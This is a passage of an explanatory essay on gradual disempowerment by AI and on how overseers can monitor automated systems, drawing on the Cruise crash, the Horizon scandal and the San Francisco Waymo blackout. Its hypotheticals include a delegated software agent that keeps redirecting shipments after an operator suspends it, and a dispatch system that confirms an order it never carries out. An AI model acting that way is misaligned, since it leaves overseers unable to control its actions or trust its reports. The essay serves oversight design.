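People do not automatically lose power when AI systems gain it. Bales separates power over others from the power to do things, and gaining the second kind does not always take it from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and also gives patients more power over their own lives. The case for active domination must therefore also assume that AI systems would be strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their labour or fear their resistance, and that force would work better for them than trade. Radical incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes likely mainly if some systems have goals with almost no limit in time or scale. Bales calls the existing arguments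 for such claims speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

The slow route needs hardly any of these assumptions. In year 8 no machine has disobeyed its operators, nobody in the city is under threat, and most residents live comfortably. They have mainly lost influence over how their care works, which is disenfranchisement on a small scale, although Bales uses the word for humanity as a whole. They would be incapacitated if the robots stopped, or if their disempowerment became absolute. Bales sets aside the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to shape, but notes that many systems with narrow goals could together disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to.

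### What has happened and what is projected

There are documented cases of companies cutting staff in favour of AI, people giving AI systems permissions that later led to damage, and governments with oil money becoming less answerable to their citizens. But no government has yet stopped needing its people's work because of AI, and nobody has observed the full spiral in which changes in the economy, culture and state reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues project it from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives".

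Jedlička thinks this projection leaves out most of the ways societies respond when technology threatens people. In his reading, the paper includes feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down. It also assumes a fairly uniform global rollout, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He expects organised conflict. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The people AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

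Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete. But he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, as Hollywood studios needed writers in 2023. The city's carers could have closed the service in year 1, but by year 8 a strike would affect at most a tenth of visits. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when fewer people have a reason to join it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to hold back a later revolt, but that is as much a projection as Jedlička's expectation of conflict.

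### AI as a normal technology

A different objection is that all this will take far longer than people fear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow spread of those products. He stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers. The last stage depends on human institutions, which change slowly.

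The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later defence of the same view, bases its argument about jobs on this slowness. Organisations have to change how they work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects the economy. The paper bases its argument about safety on resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that protection does not depend on a single barrier.

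This is a good answer to predictions of sudden upheaval but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, because dependence comes from diffusion. The change took eight years, yet the council was still harder to free from the dispatch system once the hospital and the pharmacies had adapted to it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* adds that Narayanan seems to expect very broad automation, including most of the decisions that Apple's Tim Cook makes, though its author worries about misreading him. People could move to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but it is less clear where they would move if machines did the mental work too.

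Slow diffusion gives a council time to keep its carers and write better contracts, but whether the council uses that time is a political choice. The Knight Institute's text itself recommends that policymakers invest heavily in resilience.

### Ownership, competition and voting

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. Income from machines would go to their owners, who could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. People with money would also decide which culture succeeded, because they would be paying for it. Davidson sees a serious risk of power concentrating in a small group, but he guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration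 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

His point about ownership is a strong argument that some humans would stay in charge, but a much weaker one that most residents would. Suppose the city's robots earn $1 billion a year. If all 500,000 residents own equal shares, each gets $2,000. If 1% own everything, those 5,000 people get $200,000 each and the rest get nothing. Humans own all the capital in both cases, but in the second the council may have no more practical control than if the software had kept the money.

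Defenders of the disempowerment argument also doubt that owning property or holding office would continue to give people control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people who live entirely on assets cannot earn the money back if they lose it. Demand is a poor check on culture if culture shapes what people want. Formal power does not guarantee control either, since Britain still collects taxes in the king's name though he has little say over them. Critics answer that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a seizure than a gradual loss. Both sides are partly right, since Parliament took the decisive powers by force or the threat of it and many of the remaining ones faded later.

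Competition can help or harm, depending on what buyers ask for. If two companies bid to run the city's care and only one includes 1,000 standby carers, its bid will be $50 million a year higher and will lose unless the council requires standby carers from both. No one acting alone can set such a requirement between countries. Davidson thinks the few leading states and companies could cooperate, especially with truthful AI advice. But in his attempt to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, customers reward AI products that flatter them, and cautious people use AI less and end up with a shrinking share of resources. According to a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the open question is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find more elaborate ways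 to commit their side to threats.

Davidson also asks why handing decisions to an aligned system should be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. If the dispatch system does what the council wants, the frail residents get their morning visits, and dependence does little harm on an ordinary day. But the system can still break down, and it may do what the operating company wants when the company and the council disagree. Davidson expects people to understand gradual problems better as they appear, and to respond then. This would work for the city in year 4, when half the carers are still there.

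Voting has the same limit. Residents can replace the whole council in year 8 without interference from the dispatch system, but the new council takes over the old contract and 200 carers. If it promised to restore human visits, it needs 1,800 more carers, and the college that used to train them may have closed for lack of students.

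## What overseers can see

A council elected to bring back human care would first have to find out what the robots were doing in people's homes, and nearly all its information would come from the company that runs the robots. Finding out is the sensing step of the control loop. Chin and colleagues point out that sensing is always incomplete, so the goal should determine what to measure. Sensing also includes checking what the last intervention changed, which is easy to forget once an order has gone out.

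### From a robot's action to a regulator's file

Suppose a home-care robot is due to wash a resident at eight. Its cameras and touch sensors record the visit, and its software turns the readings into a log entry such as "visit completed". The operating company combines that entry with others into a percentage for its monthly summary, which the regulator files.

Sensors can miss an event, or software can misinterpret what they detect. Chin and colleagues mention an example of each. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals obstructed the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of the aircraft. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. A care robot could similarly film a resident lying on the floor and log her as resting.

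The log leaves out whatever it has no category for. If a robot can enter only "completed" or "not completed", it has to choose one of them for a visit in which it delivered breakfast but didn't wash anyone.

Summaries lose more detail. The city's robots make 16,000 care visits a day, so if the company reports that 98% took place, 320 did not. That is tolerable if each resident misses one visit in fifty days, but the figure would be the same if 320 residents never got a visit. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review warns of the same problem with average response times, which can hide occasional delays that exceed a safety deadline.

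The figures can also arrive too late. If the regulator gets quarterly data six weeks after the quarter ends, it may take four and a half months to learn of a fault that began on the quarter's first day. Chin and colleagues compare this to a political party that stops campaigning in an area because a poll accurately showed it ahead there months ago, although a scandal has since put it behind.

Biased samples are harder to notice because collecting more data does not fix them. For example, planners who set bus fares and ticket times for office commuters overlook passengers who make several stops to run errands, who are more often women. In the city, a satisfaction survey on an app would miss residents who are too frail or confused to use it, and these residents are also the most likely to be harmed by a missed visit.

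All of this can happen at an honest company. But the operator writes the reports that others use to judge it, so it chooses the categories and averages and can leave things out. It can also refuse to give a figure, as the robotaxi companies did when Senator Markey's office asked.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the official account, summarising what Cruise later admitted.

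The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash in a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a report that was required to cover events before, during and after the crash, and it also left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report, and it left the dragging out of another report ten days after the crash.

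NHTSA therefore had a video showing what happened within about a day, along with a false account of the same event. An official who read only the reports would have believed that the car hit the woman and stopped. To learn the truth, someone had to watch the video to the end and compare it with the reports. The Justice Department does not say when anyone at NHTSA first did so, and its account does not cover what Cruise told California's regulators.

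Some consequences came much sooner than others. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit after the crash, which eventually led the company to cease operations, according to the Cyprus Mail. The Justice Department's investigation became public in January 2024 (Liedtke, 2024). That September, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). In November, Cruise admitted giving the agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year term.

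The two fines totaled $2 million and came about a year after the crash, so losing the permit was probably the heavier penalty. The crash was fairly easy to reconstruct because it happened on a public street, another driver was involved, and there was a video. If a care robot injured someone who lived alone and could not speak clearly, the company's log might be the only account.

### The good regulator theorem

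Cruise's car responded in a way that would have been reasonable if nobody had been lying underneath it. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem concerns the match between situations and responses. A regulator is anything meant to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or a council. The theorem states that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a model of the system it regulates.

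"Model" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose the city's care service is in one of several states s each morning, officials choose a response r, and the two together determine the outcome. The best regulator makes outcomes vary least, as measured by their entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that officials sometimes respond to the same state in two ways. If the responses lead to different outcomes, the officials could make the results steadier by always choosing the one that leads to the more common outcome. If both lead to the same outcome, one response is unnecessary. The simplest best policy therefore has exactly one response for each state, written r = h(s). In the theorem, a "model" is only this table of states and responses.

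Robots may be idle because they are charging, in which case officials should wait, or because the network has failed, in which case officials should send human carers. Officials who can see only that the robots are idle will sometimes respond wrongly. But they do not need to distinguish between states that call for the same response, so the council can govern without knowing where each of 20,000 robots is.

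The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It assumes that the regulator can respond to the true state, so it doesn't cover faulty sensors or false reports, the failures that matter most here. It also counts any steady outcome as good regulation, even a bad one, so a care service that consistently failed to wash anyone would be perfectly regulated. It doesn't require understanding either, since officials could learn the table by heart. Chin and colleagues want a decision-maker's model to capture every feature necessary for control, including social structures and the later effects of an intervention. This is sensible, but it goes well beyond what Conant and Ashby proved.

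### The Post Office and Horizon

Unlike NHTSA, which had a video to compare with Cruise's report, the subpostmasters who ran local branches of the British Post Office had little evidence to check the Horizon accounting software against. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office used its data to accuse people of theft and false accounting. According to the BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. This is consistent with the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) figure of more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015. Some people spent long periods in prison, and the public inquiry found that more than 13 may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

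The rules of evidence made these convictions easier. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a 1984 law required anyone relying on a computer's output in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that requirement in 1997. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If there is such evidence, whoever relies on the computer must prove that it was reliable.

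A subpostmaster could see little beyond her own branch's figures, while Fujitsu and the Post Office were in a much better position to know about faults across the network. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, found that people at the Post Office knew or should have known that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. The BBC quotes him as saying that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of defects in the later version.

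It took a civil case to overcome the presumption. About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, and Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main contentions in two judgments, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. He gave the judgment on Horizon itself on 16 December 2019, as the law blog ObiterJ (2025) records. Defendants in the earlier trials had mostly lacked the evidence available to this court, including Fujitsu's own records of known errors, analysis by computer experts on both sides, and testimony from a former Fujitsu engineer that staff changed branch data remotely. The number of claimants also mattered, because an unexplained shortfall that may look like theft in one person's case points to the software when hundreds of people report the same problem.

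Correction was slow even then. Sir Wyn dates the prosecutions in England and Wales to between 2000 and 2013, and the first courts to quash convictions did so in December 2020 and April 2021. By July 2025, courts had cleared 111 people, he said in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. That is about 12% of those convicted. Parliament cleared most of the others with an Act that became law on 24 May 2024, about 24 years after the first prosecutions. Compensation is unfinished. The government had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

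In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether to keep the presumption. One practical argument for keeping it is that computer evidence now appears in huge numbers of cases, including routine driving offences, and proving each time that the software worked could slow the courts badly. The government therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as the output of accounting programs or automated reports from hospital devices. The reform would not cover photographs, video and other material that a device merely records.

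Distinguishing the entries a robot's software generates from recordings would help people who oversee robots. A care robot's software writes the entry "visit completed", while its camera records footage. Cruise's software missed the woman under the car, but the video showed her. Recordings can go missing or be faked, but they depend less on how the system under examination interprets events.

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, with no AI or robots. The case is strong evidence that institutions can trust a machine over hundreds of people for years, even when some of their staff know it makes mistakes. It doesn't show how hard an AI system's errors would be to find once somebody looked.

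### When a system confirms an order

Overseers also need to know whether their orders have taken effect. The piece in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator discovers that the system's data are unreliable and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service, even after the deadline for cancelling them safely. Shipments are still going to the wrong places, although the operator's screen shows that the order was acknowledged.

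When officials give an order, a confirmation shows only that one component received it. The order still has to reach every process that holds delegated authority and every job already in a queue. Suppose the council withdraws the dispatch system's permission to open residents' front doors, and the screen shows that the permission is gone. If dispatch has already sent the robots tonight's list of visits, with door codes that work until morning, the robots will keep opening doors, even if the system isn't resisting the order. To find out whether the order worked, officials would have to check the codes and the robots' movements and, above all, test some of the doors.

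Dispatch had confirmed the council's earlier order to visit the frailest residents first, but did not carry it out. The same check, writing down when the robots arrived at twenty of those residents' homes, could have revealed this within days instead of three months.

An AI system can also describe its own behaviour fluently, but the piece argues that its description cannot establish that an action was authorised or that an intervention worked. Overseers can read the system's reasoning instead, but this has become less dependable because the reasoning of some 2026 models is harder to monitor. In May 2026, after interviews with 25 experts, the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that today's oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode, absent effective intervention". This conclusion is based on expert judgment rather than measurement, but if it is right, overseers will have to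 rely more on what they can check in the physical world.

### Evidence from outside the system

A second set of sensors helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the robots log 320 visits a day that never took place, and the council's housing office installs its own counters on residents' doors. If the counters miss 2% of these, only about six a day will go unnoticed. But this assumes the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. If the counters send their data over the operating company's network, one fault there could corrupt both records, just as a spare airspeed sensor of the same type could have iced up with the others on Flight 447. A door counter also can't detect whether a robot that enters washes the resident.

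Overseers also need records that the system cannot rewrite. The Eurasia Review piece asks for separate records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register their effects. One common technique is to give each log entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ is its fingerprint, and H is a function for which finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Anyone who changes an old entry changes every later fingerprint too. If the regulator receives the latest fingerprint each hour, it can detect later changes to entries already logged by then. The technique doesn't prevent the robot from logging something false, and Cruise's report would have passed this test.

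People therefore have to check visits in person. Suppose 1% of the 16,000 daily visits are false entries, and inspectors check n visits at random. The chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300. If only one visit in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have just a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors making 300 checks a day would need about ten days to reach 95%. They have to choose the visits at random and keep the choice secret, because a company that knows where they are going can send its best robots there. If a check takes a carer as long as a visit, 300 a day would occupy 38 of the 200 carers the city still has in year 8.

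Complaints from the public cost much less and can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are a biased sample. If 2,000 residents cannot use a phone and all the missed visits are theirs, a telephone complaints line could receive no calls even while the service failed them every day. Neighbours, relatives and pharmacists would have to be able to complain for them. Complaints are also easy to dismiss one at a time, as the subpostmasters found. An office independent of the operating company would therefore need to collect them, compare them by date, district and software version, and have the power to demand the logs.

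## Whether human supervisors can keep up

By collecting complaints and demanding logs, an office can find out what went wrong last month. While the robots are working, the 40 remote supervisors who answer their questions do most of the judging. The supervisors may get more questions than they can answer. They may also approve whatever a robot suggests because its suggestions are usually right, or lose the skill needed to recognise a bad one.

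### How a backlog forms

Suppose each of the invented city's 20,000 robots asks for help once every 50 hours. The 40 supervisors then get 400 requests an hour. If each request takes three minutes, one supervisor can answer 20 an hour and all 40 can answer 800, so they are busy half the time.

This is generous staffing if the robots run into trouble independently of one another. The hourly total would rarely fall outside 340 to 460. The Erlang C formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the chance that a request has to wait at all. It assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times follow an exponential distribution. For the city on an ordinary day, the chance is about 1 in 18,000. A manager who looked at a year of ordinary days could reasonably conclude that the city had too many supervisors.

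But a blackout, a wrong map or a faulty software update can affect thousands of robots at the same moment. Suppose every one of the 4,000 cars asks for help once an hour, while the other 16,000 robots continue to make 320 requests an hour between them. Demand is then 4,320, and the backlog grows by the difference between demand and capacity:

4,320 − 800 = 3,520 requests an hour

If the fault lasts one hour and demand then returns to 400 requests an hour, the supervisors can answer 400 old requests an hour on top of the new ones, so they need 8.8 hours to clear the backlog. If they answer in order of arrival, a robot that asks at the end of the fault waits 4.4 hours for three minutes of help. Keeping up during the fault would take 216 supervisors, while ordinary demand requires only 20.

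A real queue could be shorter than this, because some robots would solve their problem while they waited, or longer, because others would get stuck behind a stalled robot and ask for help too. Supervisors could take urgent requests first, but they would need a way to recognise them, and the software that sorts requests might have the same fault as the robots.

A backlog does less harm if the robots can wait safely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck that gets no reply to a request would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A care robot holding someone halfway out of bed has no similarly safe way to wait.

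### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

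The first traffic signals failed around noon. Waymo (2026) stated in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to The Voice of San Francisco, it said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had not done so earlier because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

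Accounts of the evening disagree about how many cars stopped. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Both reported a count of stops as a count of cars. In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm, and 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area. So at most 829 cars stopped, with an average of about 1.9 stops per car. Waymo also attributed some of the stops to other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers.

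Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but Waymo would not tell the hearing how long the cars had blocked the road first. People had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. KQED reports that, by Waymo's count, its roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more. According to city records, first responders moved cars in at least four incidents. Neither Waymo nor the city has explained the difference.

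The most detailed account of the effects is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. It lists three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of an emergency response:

- At 2:20 pm the first fire crew reached the burning substation, found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for other units.
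- At 5:14 pm dispatchers sent out an ambulance, and a disabled car stopped it on the way. Staff first called Waymo at 5:28 and were still asking at 5:55 when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm firefighters set out for a working fire. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a car blocked a later one, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

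City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. That day the dispatchers also had to deal with about 1,200 more emergency calls than usual, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. The mayor eventually contacted the company's executives himself and got through almost at once. That solved the problem in this case, but other callers had no such contact.

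The surge in requests does not explain the earliest problems. A car was in the way at the substation more than two and a half hours before the surge, and dispatchers were calling the hotline by about 3 pm. But the surge does fit the timing of reports to the city, which cover 42 incidents and peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. In the invented city, too, robots are still waiting long after the bad hour is over.

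Nobody outside Waymo knows how many agents were working that evening. KQED reported that the company employs 70 remote operators, but Waymo's figure of about 70 counts only those on duty at any one time. That figure dates from 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout. If agents work 40 hours a week, filling 70 places around the clock takes roughly 300 people. Agents answer requests from a shared pool, so those in Michigan or the Philippines can help when one city has unusually many. This would help less if a software fault affected every city at once, because no city would be quiet enough to free up agents.

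Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, sent the same day, describes normal operation. Agents answer within seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies, so slow replies hardly matter on most days. They mattered a great deal on the evening of the blackout, because cars that requested confirmation stayed where they were until they got it.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a district as blacked out. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo can send this information to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals don't have to ask anyone. The company also told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers. Since July 2026, state law has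 required a human operator to answer the first responders' line within 30 seconds. Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that a newer California rule will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

The blackout is good evidence that one problem affecting many cars at once can overwhelm remote staff who cope easily on other days. The evidence comes from one company on one evening, and staff had a simple question to answer from the cars. Koopman took the blackout as a warning, telling Roy (2025), in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." He and another researcher, Missy Cummings, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

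### Watching a machine that rarely fails

More supervisors would shorten the queue, but they might still overlook a robot's mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong.

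People are bad at keeping watch for long periods. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. A plant can require its operators to write down readings at regular intervals, but they can do this without noticing what the numbers are. Alarms can monitor the plant instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms have failed.

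Even if people never got bored, they would still face Bainbridge's other difficulty, which is that they can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them. The plant installed the computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and they may look acceptable for too long because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a care robot with a weakening motor could draw more and more current and keep lifting residents normally, so staff might not notice the fault until the robot dropped someone.

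The city's supervisors each answer about ten requests an hour instead of staring at screens, which spares them some of the boredom. But if nearly every plan a robot proposes is sound, they will have trouble spotting the few bad ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

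The city's supervisors handle 9,600 requests a day. If one in 1,000 involves a harmful proposal from the robot, supervisors would see about ten harmful proposals a day and, if they missed 30% of them, approve about three. Judging a plan is a different task from spotting a tool in a picture, so the true miss rate could be much lower or higher. Each supervisor would see a harmful proposal about once in 12 eight-hour shifts.

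### Trusting the machine too much

Supervisors may also see a problem and follow the machine anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight, either by acting on its bad advice or by missing a problem it did not flag.

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency, even after seeing it make a mistake. A robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room on the way. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Outside the meeting room, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the way the volunteers had come in. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes before. In a small follow-up trial, the robot pointed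 to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they knew.

The volunteers may have assumed that no university would put them in real danger, and the route in the main experiment was not obviously wrong. They were members of the public under stress, with no training in how the robot fails. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can still trust a robot after seeing it make one error, but weak evidence about supervisors who have worked with the same machines for a year.

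In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, people with it were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it. When it was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors.

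These figures help explain why people defer. If the assistant is right with probability p, the average gain in accuracy is 25p − 15(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above 37.5%. Consulting almost any decent assistant therefore improves a person's accuracy on average. But the city employs supervisors mainly for the cases when the robot is wrong, and when the assistant was wrong, participants did worse than they would have alone. The participants were solving puzzles on a screen, and people might check more carefully when a resident's safety is at stake. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their accuracy, but wrong advice still did harm.

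The same concern applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person and may ask for permission before certain steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi discussed how people approve agents' actions in 2026. Approving usually takes one click, while refusing means finding an alternative and delaying the job. A supervisor who approves a bad plan may be blamed later, but day to day only refusing is inconvenient.

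A high volume of requests makes this worse. In the bad hour, the 40 supervisors could avoid any backlog by spending 33 seconds on each request instead of three minutes. The operating company's records would then show that a person approved every action and no robot had to wait, even though the supervisors had barely looked at the requests. A regulator would need to know how long the supervisors took, how often they refused, and how many of their refusals were right.

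### Losing the skill

Even with plenty of time, a supervisor has to know what a good decision looks like. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this knowledge too. Physical skills fade when people don't use them, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An expert who has only monitored for years may therefore be a beginner again when she has to take over. She also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a remote supervisor joins when a robot is already in trouble and has three minutes.

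Bainbridge also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors won't have. In year 1 the city can recruit its supervisors from 2,000 carers who know how a frail person reacts to being lifted. By year 8 it has 200 carers, and some of the supervisors may never have washed or lifted anyone.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without the AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three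 months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the speed of the fall in their results is striking. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier, and tired doctors may find less. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, of which 734 used AI. The fall of six percentage points is therefore consistent with a loss of skill but does not establish it. The researchers also didn't follow the doctors for years, so it is unknown whether the fall would continue, level off or reverse with practice.

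If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it while still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. A supervisor who did the work by hand once a month would get far less practice than that.

Remote staff may also lack the relevant experience from the start. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that about half of Waymo's remote agents hold a foreign driving licence instead of an American one. Waymo replies in its letter that it trains them in local road rules and retrains every agent every six months. Neither side has published figures comparing the two groups' answers, so we don't know whether the licence makes a difference. A driving test also covers little of what an agent needs during a blackout.

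### What better design and training can do

Better design and training can each help with part of the problem, though some remedies make another part worse. Better screens could let people decide faster, drills could keep them alert and skilled, and better software could leave them only the few hard questions that need human judgment.

The city's choice of remedy greatly affects the queue. The table shows the bad hour again with one change at a time.

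| Change | Requests in the bad hour | Requests supervisors can answer | Backlog afterwards | Hours to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,320 | 800 | 3,520 | 8.8 |
| Each request takes 90 seconds | 4,320 | 1,600 | 2,720 | 2.3 |
| Each request takes four minutes | 4,320 | 600 | 3,720 | 18.6 |
| Nine in ten cars no longer need to ask | 720 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

A screen that halves the handling time shortens the recovery a lot but still leaves thousands of robots waiting. Preventing the requests works much better, and Waymo did this by giving its cars information about the blackout. However, one decision then replaces thousands of separate ones. If someone marks the wrong district as blacked out, every car there gets the same wrong information, and no agent looks at the individual intersections. That risk is worth taking for a simple question about traffic lights, but it would not be for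 8,000 home-care robots, because each resident may need something different.

The cars could also wait somewhere better. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the blackout supports his four-year effort to get a minimum requirement for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". Industry standards use that term for, roughly, the safe state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. He distinguishes cars that simply pause from those that keep moving safely or reach such a state while they wait for help. Such a rule would not shorten the queue for help, but it could keep the waiting cars out of an ambulance's way.

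Interface design can also reduce automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for instance by deciding for themselves first. People relied on wrong suggestions less often than with ordinary explanations, though they still sometimes did, and they liked the most effective designs least. If this method added a minute to each request, the city's supervisors could still answer 600 an hour, well above the normal 400. But as the table shows, they would need more than twice as long to recover from the bad hour. The city would therefore have to let supervisors skip the extra step in an emergency, when they are most likely to accept a bad suggestion.

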